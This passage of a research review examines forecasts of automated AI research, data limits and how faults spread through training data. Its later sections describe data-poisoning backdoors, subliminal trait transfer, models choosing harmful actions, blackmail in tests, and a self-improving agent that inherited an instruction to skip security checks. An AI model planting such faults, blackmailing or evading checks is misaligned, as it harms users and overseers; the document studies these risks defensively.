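Most of the gap could come from the difference between a researcher's productivity and a company's, because research takes chips as well as researchers' time. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts pay at about a third of the cost of research. At that share, under a standard economic assumption, a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity raises total research effort only 1.6-fold. That is almost exactly the figure in the third row, so the gap could exist even if Anthropic's staff judged their own productivity correctly.

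Naam also stresses that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace. If research effort grew ninefold in a year while software efficiency tripled, the returns to research would be 0.5 instead of 1, and the loop would be half as strong. Cunningham and colleagues consider their own figure of 9 per cent generous, so the two positions are closer than their headline figures. Both imply that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration in September.

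METR's later finding allows a rough comparison with Naam's figures and the staff survey's. Suppose better software and more training compute each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress. If compute kept growing at the old rate, software progress must have become three times as fast for the total to double. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, it made software progress about 2.6 times as fast. This falls between the two earlier estimates, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total implies a range of 1.5 to 4.2 for AI's effect on software progress, which is too wide to show which estimate is closer.

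### Today's loop and full automation

The feedback loop can be too weak to run away today even if estimates of r above 1 are correct, because r describes what would happen once AI did all the research and research effort rose in step with software efficiency. People still do much of the work, so effort rises more slowly than software improves. The 9 per cent figure describes this partly automated state.

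Automating the remaining work would therefore be enough to make the loop nearly twice as strong, without any change in how quickly ideas get harder to find. But if r is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, even full automation would only bring the loop to the threshold.

Progress could also speed up and then stall before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect one if AI speeds up only some parts of research. For instance, if a program already runs at half the speed a chip allows, AI can at most double its speed. After that, the parts of research that AI doesn't improve limit overall progress. OpenAI's uneven success rates make a growth spurt a realistic possibility.

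METR has tested agents on one such problem, the public contest to train the small language model NanoGPT fastest. It gave six AI models a highly optimised program and let each spend up to $10,000 per attempt. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cut training time by about 1 and 1.5 per cent. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent reduction, so the agents were worse value over the full budget. Stronger models have appeared since that test in July.

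### How long a task AI can do

Many forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR published new figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* on 20 November 2026. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working month around September 2027 and a working year around October 2028.

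However, a model that can do a month's work in the test might not be able to do a month of AI research. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) points out that the test's tasks are all scored automatically by software, involve no other agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. The estimates are also imprecise for the longest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for one model.

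Naam argued in November that figures from inside the companies show agents handling much shorter tasks than forecasts based on benchmark scores predicted. At a success rate of 80 per cent, agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The forecast task lengths were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

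Choosing an 80 per cent success rate makes a large difference. OpenAI's agents succeeded at nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their horizon at 50 per cent was probably between two and three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Some of the gap is unsurprising, because METR times people who are skilled but new to the problem, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast.

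OpenAI's data also suggests rapid growth on longer tasks. In both March and October, success was about ten percentage points lower for tasks of four to eight hours than for tasks half as long. Between those months, success rose by 22 or 23 points for both lengths. If doubling the length of a task lowers success by about ten points, the length agents could handle at a given success rate roughly quadrupled in seven months. That is a doubling about every three and a half months, as in METR's tests. This is a crude calculation from four numbers, and researchers may have given the agents easier tasks. Still, Naam's evidence seems stronger on how reliable agents are than on how fast they are improving.

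### What AI researchers expected in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025, before most of this growth. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from a coding assistant to a collaborator and then to an independent researcher. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

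The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found some through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and others by asking participants for names. People who took the subject seriously were probably more likely to take part. Company researchers know more about unpublished work, but have more reason to believe in it.

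Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to keep more of their best research systems to themselves, because a company might gain more by using scarce chips for its own research than by selling access, and because releasing a model helps competitors. Others thought the need to raise money would force companies to release their models. Events at Anthropic have so far supported the majority's view, at least for a time. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up includes three models that the company trained between July and October and had not released when METR reported. Published figures may therefore be months behind the research they measure.

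### Forecasts and how to test them

The forecasts differ in both what they predict and when they expect it. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That would be full automation, which might or might not lead to an intelligence explosion. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

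In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency, would be three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8 per cent. Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up suggests that at least one company is already nearly halfway to a threefold speed-up. METR's estimate is also higher than the 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

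The most useful evidence would come from a randomised trial of the kind Cunningham and colleagues propose. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others a model that scores ten points lower, then compare what they discover. At the threshold, teams with the newer model would achieve 4.7 times as much as the others. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies 2.4 times, and Naam's implies 1.2 to 1.4 times, so even a fairly small trial could distinguish between these predictions. At OpenAI's recent pace, models improve by ten points in about seven months, so a company could repeat the trial several times before the end of 2028 and see whether the gain per point was rising.

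The table lists other observations that would help over the next two years. A single outcome can favour one forecaster over another, though it cannot refute a forecast of 20 or 60 per cent.

| Forecast | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2026: fully automated model improvement at xAI no later than 2027 | xAI trains a new model without people directing the research | People still direct it at the end of 2027 |
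| Mowshowitz, November 2026: full recursive self-improvement possible in 2027 | Anthropic's rate of progress doubles again within a year | The rate stays where it is or falls back |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Researchers credit agents with most of the main ideas behind a new model | Agents carry out experiments well but still choose poor ones |
| Clark, May 2026: 60 per cent chance of AI that could build its successor by the end of 2028 | Agents succeed at nearly all kinds of research task, including long ones | Success at some essential tasks levels off |
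| Experts and superforecasters, August 2025: a threefold acceleration by 2029 is unlikely | Growth at the leading companies stays below three times the old rate | Several companies pass three times the old rate |
| Naam, September 2026: no sudden explosion any time soon | Progress slows when growth in staff, spending and chips slows | Progress keeps accelerating even when that growth slows |

A deliberate slowdown by AI companies could make these tests harder to interpret, because the dates in the table could pass without an explosion even if the loop had become strong enough to cause one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

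## Whether data limits the loop or drives it

Most models of an intelligence explosion include researchers and chips but no limit on data. Developers may be running out of human text, which could slow the loop. But better data may also explain much of past software progress, and if AI systems can make such data themselves, it could keep the loop going without new chips.

### How long human text will last

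*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known forecast of when developers will use up the public text that people have written. The 2024 version estimates the stock of text from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, the paper puts the stock at 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

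They judged that only 10 to 40 per cent of web text was good enough to train on, even after removing duplicates. But a developer can train a model on the same text more than once, and they treated this as multiplying the supply by three to five. These adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets of the time contained about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would grow 40-fold, and use up the supply, in a little over four years. The median forecast was therefore 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Because demand was growing so fast, a larger supply would delay that date only a little. Twice as much text would last less than ten months longer. The whole web, including pages that search engines don't reach, may hold six times as much text as the indexed part, but that would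 add only about two years.

In 2026 compute is still growing faster than the supply of text, according to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) estimates that if today's largest models already use nearly all the public text, a next generation with 100 times as much compute could have only about a tenth of the text it needs. The best results come from enlarging the model and its training text in step, so 100 times as much compute ideally calls for about ten times as much text. Repeating the text would close part of the gap. According to research summarised in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), up to four passes are almost as good as new text, but the gains then fall off quickly.

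AI progress has continued because developers have changed what they train on. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports that the later stages of training have begun to use more compute than pretraining. These stages rely on carefully chosen data and synthetic tasks.

A shortage of text should also hinder a software-driven explosion less than it hinders ordinary scaling. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that software progress reduces the amount of data needed, and that researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment. The loop therefore doesn't need an ever-growing supply of data, though it may still need increasingly better data if software progress comes from improving the data.

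### What software progress is made of

In February 2026 Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimated that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold. The tenfold estimate is hard to reconcile with the fairly similar designs of OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released nearly six years later. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's.

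One explanation is better data. Ho credits the best argument for it to the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote in August 2025 that developers had moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do well. Developers were also spending heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. This spending shows how much developers value data, but it is weak evidence of how much the data improves their models.

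Distillation gives a better idea of the possible gains. DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of the larger model BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities and took only 3 per cent of the compute to train. But the 3 per cent figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and DistilBERT did not surpass BERT. Distillation helps to explain why the compute needed for existing abilities falls so quickly, but it explains less about how the leading models improve.

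Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with different combinations of the two. The models then answered questions from ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 one cut it 3.7-fold.

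Together, the two changes produced a 15-fold improvement in six years, or 1.57-fold a year, far below Ho's estimate. The experiment left out synthetic data, reinforcement learning and any gains that appear only in large models. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can learn from poor text as well as good. Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same web archive, and refining a fixed archive can bring only limited gains.

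*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) supports a different explanation, that a few inventions become more valuable as training runs grow. The researchers compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. In the first version of the paper, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. In the current version, the transformer is 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a low standard of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. Most of the other improvements they tested each less than doubled efficiency, and those gains did not grow with scale.

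Such inventions can make software appear to improve when nobody has discovered anything new. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. If training runs grew tenfold a year, this one algorithm would make measured efficiency rise by 86 per cent a year for a decade. The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger models of one design whose measured efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year against LSTMs, but not at all against ordinary transformers.

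They extended their curves to the compute used by notable models in 2023, and could explain a 3,360-fold improvement since 2012. The transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of text accounted for 88 per cent of this on a logarithmic scale. An earlier estimate of the total improvement was 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 for data and everything else they did not include. But their LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute in those 2023 training runs, so the result depends on a very long extrapolation.

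The two experiments also used different measures. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, while Patel and Han used exam-style questions. Training on text that resembles an exam especially helps models answer such questions. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) is sympathetic to the view that most progress on specialised tests comes from data, but doubts that this is true in general. He estimates that better-quality text has brought only a two- to fourfold gain since GPT-2. He thinks developers gained more by learning how to use text, for example by training on more of it instead of repeating a small amount many times.

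### What each answer implies

Fast software progress makes an explosion look more likely, because it means researchers have achieved more for the same effort. The table shows what different rates of progress imply for r, the returns to research effort, if effort triples every year. The last column assumes that progress would be half as fast if training runs stopped growing, a possibility Forethought raises.

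| Gain in software efficiency per year | r | r if half of the progress depends on larger training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Ho's best guess for r is well above the threshold of 1, but the correction lowers it to almost exactly 1. Ho concluded that a software-driven explosion was less likely than he had thought. He still gave about a 15 per cent chance that software would become 100,000 times as efficient within a year if AI research were automated.

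The 88 per cent that Gundlach and colleagues found would be too large a correction. If someone invented the transformer today, developers would get nearly all of its benefit at once, because their training runs are already large. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could also benefit from such inventions this way, if small experiments were enough to find them.

If progress comes mainly from data, a fixed supply of chips may matter less. Ho suggests that better practice tasks alone might even drive an intelligence explosion. He notes that AI improved considerably over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger training runs do. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data came from trying different selections and seeing which worked best. Automated researchers could do a lot of this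 work, though they would need compute for the trials.

However, data could become harder to improve. Until now, developers have mostly improved it by filtering what people have written or paying experts to produce more. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI surpasses the best experts, it will have to produce better examples than any person could. It will also have to learn about its own inventions without the millions of articles and programs from which it learned about the transformer. Forethought expects that AI might at first be worse than people at using techniques it has just discovered.

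Forethought argues that these problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they would be about equally severe at every step. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, where each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, all the doublings together would fit within 19 months. If every doubling took 50 per cent longer, they would fit within about 28 months. The acceleration would disappear only if making good data became about a third harder with every doubling, on top of the difficulty already in the example, and nobody has measured whether it would.

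### Whether AI can make its own training data

AI can already make good training data for itself when software can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of its attempts. In 50 attempts, it has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one right answer, which the software can pick out. The model then learns from a better answer than it usually gives and can move on to harder problems. Without the check, about 95 per cent of the answers it learned from would be wrong.

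This works well in mathematics and programming because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof, and a program passes or fails its tests. Neither check requires a person who could have solved the problem, so a model can keep improving after it has surpassed its teachers. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in a similar way. It searched through possible moves to improve on its first guess, trained on the result, and began the next search with a better guess.

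Genewein and colleagues think language models could improve similarly, by thinking about a problem for longer and then learning from the result. AI has already made a lot of progress in mathematics. For example, it has proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force.

Training on AI output is riskier when the output isn't checked. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ilia Shumailov and others as evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own output stop improving and can get worse, a problem called model collapse. One cause is that rare material disappears from the training data. If one sentence in 1,000 is about an unusual subject, a random sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the subject can't write about it, so models trained on its output never encounter it.

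Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that models do not collapse if developers keep the original human data and add synthetic data to it. Every new model can then learn about the unusual subject from the original text. Developers have little reason to throw away their human data, so model collapse is a weak argument against an explosion. But their finding also implies that human data will remain useful even when AI can write unlimited text. Forethought notes that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often works less well than a mix that includes some human data.

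Even where software can check the answers, somebody has to invent the tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, tested whether AI agents can do this. They chose 24 existing tasks in software, scientific computing and business administration, and had the model DeepSeek V4 Pro attempt each one six times. An agent then had 45 minutes to study one of these tasks and a record of the attempts at it, and to write a new task that would test the same skills and expose the same weaknesses.

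The score for each new task is the product of three numbers:

score = validity × difficulty × coverage

Validity is 1 if the task works and is really new, and 0 if it has a serious flaw, such as a checker that accepts wrong answers. Difficulty is 1 if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the new task between one and four times in six attempts, and 0 otherwise, because a model learns little from tasks it always or never solves. Coverage measures how many of the tricky decisions in the original task also come up in the new one. An agent gets full marks for including about 60 per cent of them, since a task with all of them would be little more than a copy.

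The five agents averaged between 0.10 and 0.18 out of 1. They were good at reproducing the tricky decisions, but 75 to 85 per cent of their tasks were too easy or too hard. An agent can only find out how hard a task is by having the other model try it, which takes time. With three hours instead of 45 minutes, the best agent, Kimi K3, raised its score from 0.18 to 0.54. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which wrote tasks for itself, got the difficulty right most often but had the lowest score, because many of those tasks were too similar to the originals.

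Kimi K3 spent about $12 on each usable task, whether it had 45 minutes or three hours. Luo and colleagues conclude that agents can write good training tasks, but not efficiently. But at that price a million tasks would cost $12 million, which is little for companies that spend billions on data. The true cost would be higher, because the $12 excludes the compute used to try out and judge the tasks. It might also be hard to write a million tasks that differ enough from one another. Luo and colleagues did not train a model on the new tasks, so the experiment can't show how much a model would learn from them.

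### If good data exists only for checkable tasks

AI may learn to make good data for some kinds of work long before others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. It is easy to check whether an algorithm runs faster, but much harder to check whether someone is running a hospital well. AI research could therefore accelerate while AI makes little progress at running hospitals.

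For example, suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, but adds only 70 per cent as much to AI's skill at running a hospital. Software progress would accelerate, but the skill would grow about 8 per cent more slowly with each doubling. However many doublings followed, the total gain in skill would never exceed about 3.3 times the gain from the first.

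A narrow acceleration could still have large effects. Cunningham and colleagues think it might include algorithm design and much of mathematics and programming, and some of the progress might eventually spread to work that is harder to check. Developers could also use their growing revenue to buy data about other kinds of work, but this would probably take longer than improving software.

A shortage of data could hold back even a narrow acceleration, because parts of AI research are hard to check. Forethought notes that there is plenty of data on programming but much less on research taste, such as the ability to choose a promising experiment. Developers might have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. Genewein and colleagues consider evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement, since nobody yet has a fast, reliable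 and general way to judge superhuman work.

Forethought expects a narrow acceleration to broaden quickly. AI that was superhuman at AI research could invent a way of learning that needed no more examples than a person does, and developers could then gather enough data for most jobs within a few months. Trained models often do badly outside their own field, but learning methods such as AlphaZero's and the transformer architecture have carried over well to other fields. This is good evidence that a better learning method would be useful in many fields, but it does not show that AI could find one by practising on tasks whose answers can be checked.

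## Arguments from an intelligence explosion to greater care over training data

If data can speed up the feedback loop or hold it back, people who take an intelligence explosion seriously may have reasons to care about training data beyond copyright, privacy and bias. Four arguments of this kind are worth testing. Two come from papers about data and self-improving AI, a third draws on experiments showing how models pick up faults from data, and the fourth draws on a request economists have made to AI companies.

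### Control over data as control over the pace

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty and ends with a conclusion about regulators:

1. A system that improves its own intelligence has to get better at prediction.
2. By rewriting its own software, it can improve its predictions only up to a limit.
3. Beyond that limit it needs faster hardware and better data, which have to come from outside.
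4. Therefore the people who regulate hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms.

Benthall argues against an intelligence explosion. If hardware and data become harder to get as an AI system improves, its intelligence grows by a roughly constant amount each year instead of exponentially.

The claim about limits comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis, H, after the system has seen some data, D:

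P(H given D) = P(D given H) × P(H) ÷ P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability that the system assigned to the hypothesis before it received the data. Benthall finds four ways to predict better. The table lists them with the limit Benthall gives for each and a possible reply.

| Way to predict better | Limit | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate more accurately | A perfect calculation | Real systems only approximate the calculation, so the limit may be far away |
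| Calculate faster | The hardware | Better software has repeatedly got more out of the same chips |
| Start from a better prior | A system cannot improve its prior without evidence | Developers can test new designs on data they already have |
| Use better data | None, but the data has to come from outside | Software can check unlimited examples in mathematics and programming |

Data must eventually limit what can be learned, however good the reasoning. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, for example, even a perfect calculation leaves a typical error of 5 percentage points in the estimated chance of heads. Reducing that error to half a point takes 10,000 tosses.

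However, Benthall does not estimate how far present systems are from the limits, and the distance seems large. Software is still becoming more efficient, and models still learn from far more text than any person could read. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore become much more capable than present systems using the text developers already have.

Synthetic data weakens the argument in mathematics but hardly affects it in fields that depend on observation. Suppose a system has wrongly estimated a coin's chance of heads at 60 per cent. If it simulates a million tosses from that estimate, about 60 per cent will be heads, and it will learn nothing about the real coin. Simulations based on its own estimates also won't teach it what a drug does to patients or how a hospital's staff behave. In mathematics, however, the facts already follow from the rules, so a system with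 limited computing power can learn a great deal by working them out, which Benthall's terms would class as better calculation rather than new data.

AI research lies somewhere in between. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will succeed, but a company can find out by running an experiment on its own chips. Whoever controls the chips would therefore also control much of the data most useful to the feedback loop. Restricting text would achieve less, because anyone can easily copy it and public archives already hold billions of pages. Benthall's conclusion still holds mainly for new records of the world that only a few organisations have, such as medical results or the conversations of an AI company's users.

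### Faults that pass from one model to the next

Recursive self-improvement could also make data a route by which faults spread:

1. Each model makes or selects much of the data from which its successors learn.
2. A model can pass on a fault through this data without anyone noticing.
3. Later training does not reliably remove the fault.
4. Therefore developers should take more care over data that models make, and should start before the loop speeds up.

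The first of these premises already describes some training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude to write conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted and improved each question, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic then trained Claude models on these conversations. A model trained without the final rewriting step misbehaved in 19 per cent of test cases, compared with about 1 per cent for a model trained with it. Here the data passed on good behaviour, but the example shows how much can depend on one step that a model carries out.

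Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and others reported in 2025, is surprising evidence that faults could spread unnoticed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and ask the student about its favourite animal. In one case, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent, although the answers used for training contained no words.

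Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that reading the training data would not reveal the problem. They found a possible way to detect it, because the changes the data would make to a model's weights were correlated with the internal signal they had used to give the teacher its preference. This might help an auditor who already suspects a particular trait, but it would be harder to use when nobody knows what to look for.

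The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. The effect was strongest when this set was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. When they removed the standard opening instructions that the student had seen in training, the wolf answers fell back to about 13 per cent.

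A successor trained from scratch would probably be less exposed to subliminal learning than one built from the same base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, though it can cross between models if the questions cover a wide range of subjects. This matters in a fast take-off because companies that relied on repeated post-training to save time would keep teacher and student closely related.

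### How little corrupted data it takes

A fault can affect a model even if it is rare in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on clean text mixed with 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents. The corrupted documents were meant to teach a model to produce nonsense in one particular circumstance and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

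Spot checks would probably miss so few corrupted documents. If the clean documents were about as long as the corrupted ones, the largest training set contained roughly 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 corrupted ones. An automatic filter could easily catch nonsense but might miss a subtler fault.

This experiment is limited evidence about self-improving AI for two reasons. Souly and colleagues studied deliberate attacks, but an accidental fault might not be consistent enough for a model to learn it from a few hundred examples. The number 250 is also not a general rule. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes experiments with other kinds of corruption, in which the damage depended on both the model's size and how far its training had progressed.

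### Text about how AI behaves

Pretraining text also contains much writing about AI, including stories in which machines deceive people or refuse to be switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to behave like the AIs in this text. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. Each model then answered thousands of questions that offered a choice between a safe action and a harmful one, such as designing its successor to share its own goals instead of its developers'.

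| Training text | Harmful choices, questions related to the added documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text in which AI behaves badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text in which AI behaves well | 9% | 6% |

The bottom row is much better evidence than the one above it. With two options, random choice would score 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 may mean little, and there was no rise on the other questions. The fall to 9 per cent is far too large to explain this way, and the fall to 6 per cent on the other questions shows that the effect extended beyond the situations in the added documents. But these were small models that picked one of two written answers, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run for each kind of text.

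The worry with a self-improving system would be that models write more and more of the text about AI that their successors learn from. The experiment suggests that this could help the successors as easily as harm them, depending on what the models write.

### Whether later training removes a fault

Most of the evidence suggests that later training can weaken what a model learned earlier. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the planted fault slowly faded, though they did not test realistic post-training. Tice and colleagues found that after post-training, the model that had read extra text about badly behaved AI made fewer harmful choices than the model trained on ordinary text. The harm lasted in some other versions, where they added the text only near the end of the base model's training.

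OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about badly behaved AI. They then trained both to reason, without any safety training. The two copies still differed on questions like those in the documents. In realistic conversations, they behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as a model trained on neither set. The three models showed no clear difference when working as agents.

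Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic got a different result when they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI. In a test where a model could blackmail someone, this training cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and such gains lasted through reinforcement learning in their experiments. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical later training if they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. These results do not contradict one another, because the documents and training methods differed from OpenAI's. They show that early text can have lasting effects, but most of the lasting effects in these studies were good.

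Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much later training data it takes to undo such an effect. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional shipping office whose staff follow a charter even when it costs money. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they changed 164 of the examples to favour profit, this fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an auditor who only asked it questions would have missed the change.

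This result suggests that a small amount of good data might correct faults in the early data, but also that a small amount of bad data could undo good training. The greatest care should therefore go to the later, smaller sets of examples, which are increasingly written by models. These are also the easiest to check, since a team can read 8,192 examples but not several trillion tokens.

The most direct evidence that flaws can be inherited comes from an agent that rewrites its own instructions. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno in which flawed test tasks led such an agent to add an instruction to skip a routine security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks, even after improving themselves further on clean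 tests. People can read and delete a written instruction, but a fault in a model's weights would be harder to find.

How large a fault becomes over many generations depends on how much of it each model passes on. Suppose every generation adds one unit of some fault and inherits a fixed share of its predecessor's total.

| Share passed on | After 5 generations | After 20 generations | Endlessly many |
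|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 100% | 5 | 20 | no limit |
| 110% | 6.1 | 57 | no limit |

If later training removes half of each inherited fault, even the last model in a very long series has only twice the fault of the first. If models pass on all of a fault or make it worse, the number of generations matters a great deal, and a faster loop would produce more of them before people noticed. None of these experiments measures how much of a fault is passed on through a series of leading models. There is therefore a good case for checking model-made data, but little support for the claim that faults would build up without limit.

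### Records of where data came from

Good records would help most with faults that nobody can see in the data itself. In the experiment with the numbers, reading the lists would reveal nothing, but a record of which teacher model wrote them would let a developer remove them all. The argument for such records is that developers can't trace an inherited fault without knowing which model made which data. Developers should record the data's history as they go, because self-improving systems would change the data too quickly for people to reconstruct that history afterwards.

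*Several Issues Regarding Data Governance in AGI* (Hatta, 2025) lists tracing as one of seven problems that self-improving or self-copying AI would create for the people who govern data. The paper contains no experiments, and most of the problems do not depend on self-improvement.

| Problem | Without self-improvement |
|---|---|
| A system decides what data to collect and gets round people's consent | Partly present: programs gather web pages automatically, but people set the rules |
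| A system decides what data to keep | Partly present: AI models filter training text by rules that people write |
| Systems exchange data faster than people can follow | Possible wherever many agents work together |
| People cannot trace where data came from | Present, because models already write and sort training data |
| Nobody knows who owns what a system produces | Present for all synthetic data |
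| Copies of a system spread to countries with different laws | Present whenever people share a model across borders |
| Rules go out of date as systems change | Present, but much worse if progress accelerates |

Self-improvement would add to the tracing problem because each version could also change how the next one processes data, so an old record might no longer explain what happened to a document. Speed would add to the difficulty. Suppose a company finds a fault in a model six months after it began using the model to write training data. Two generations of successors may have inherited the fault if each generation takes three months, and six may have if each takes one month.

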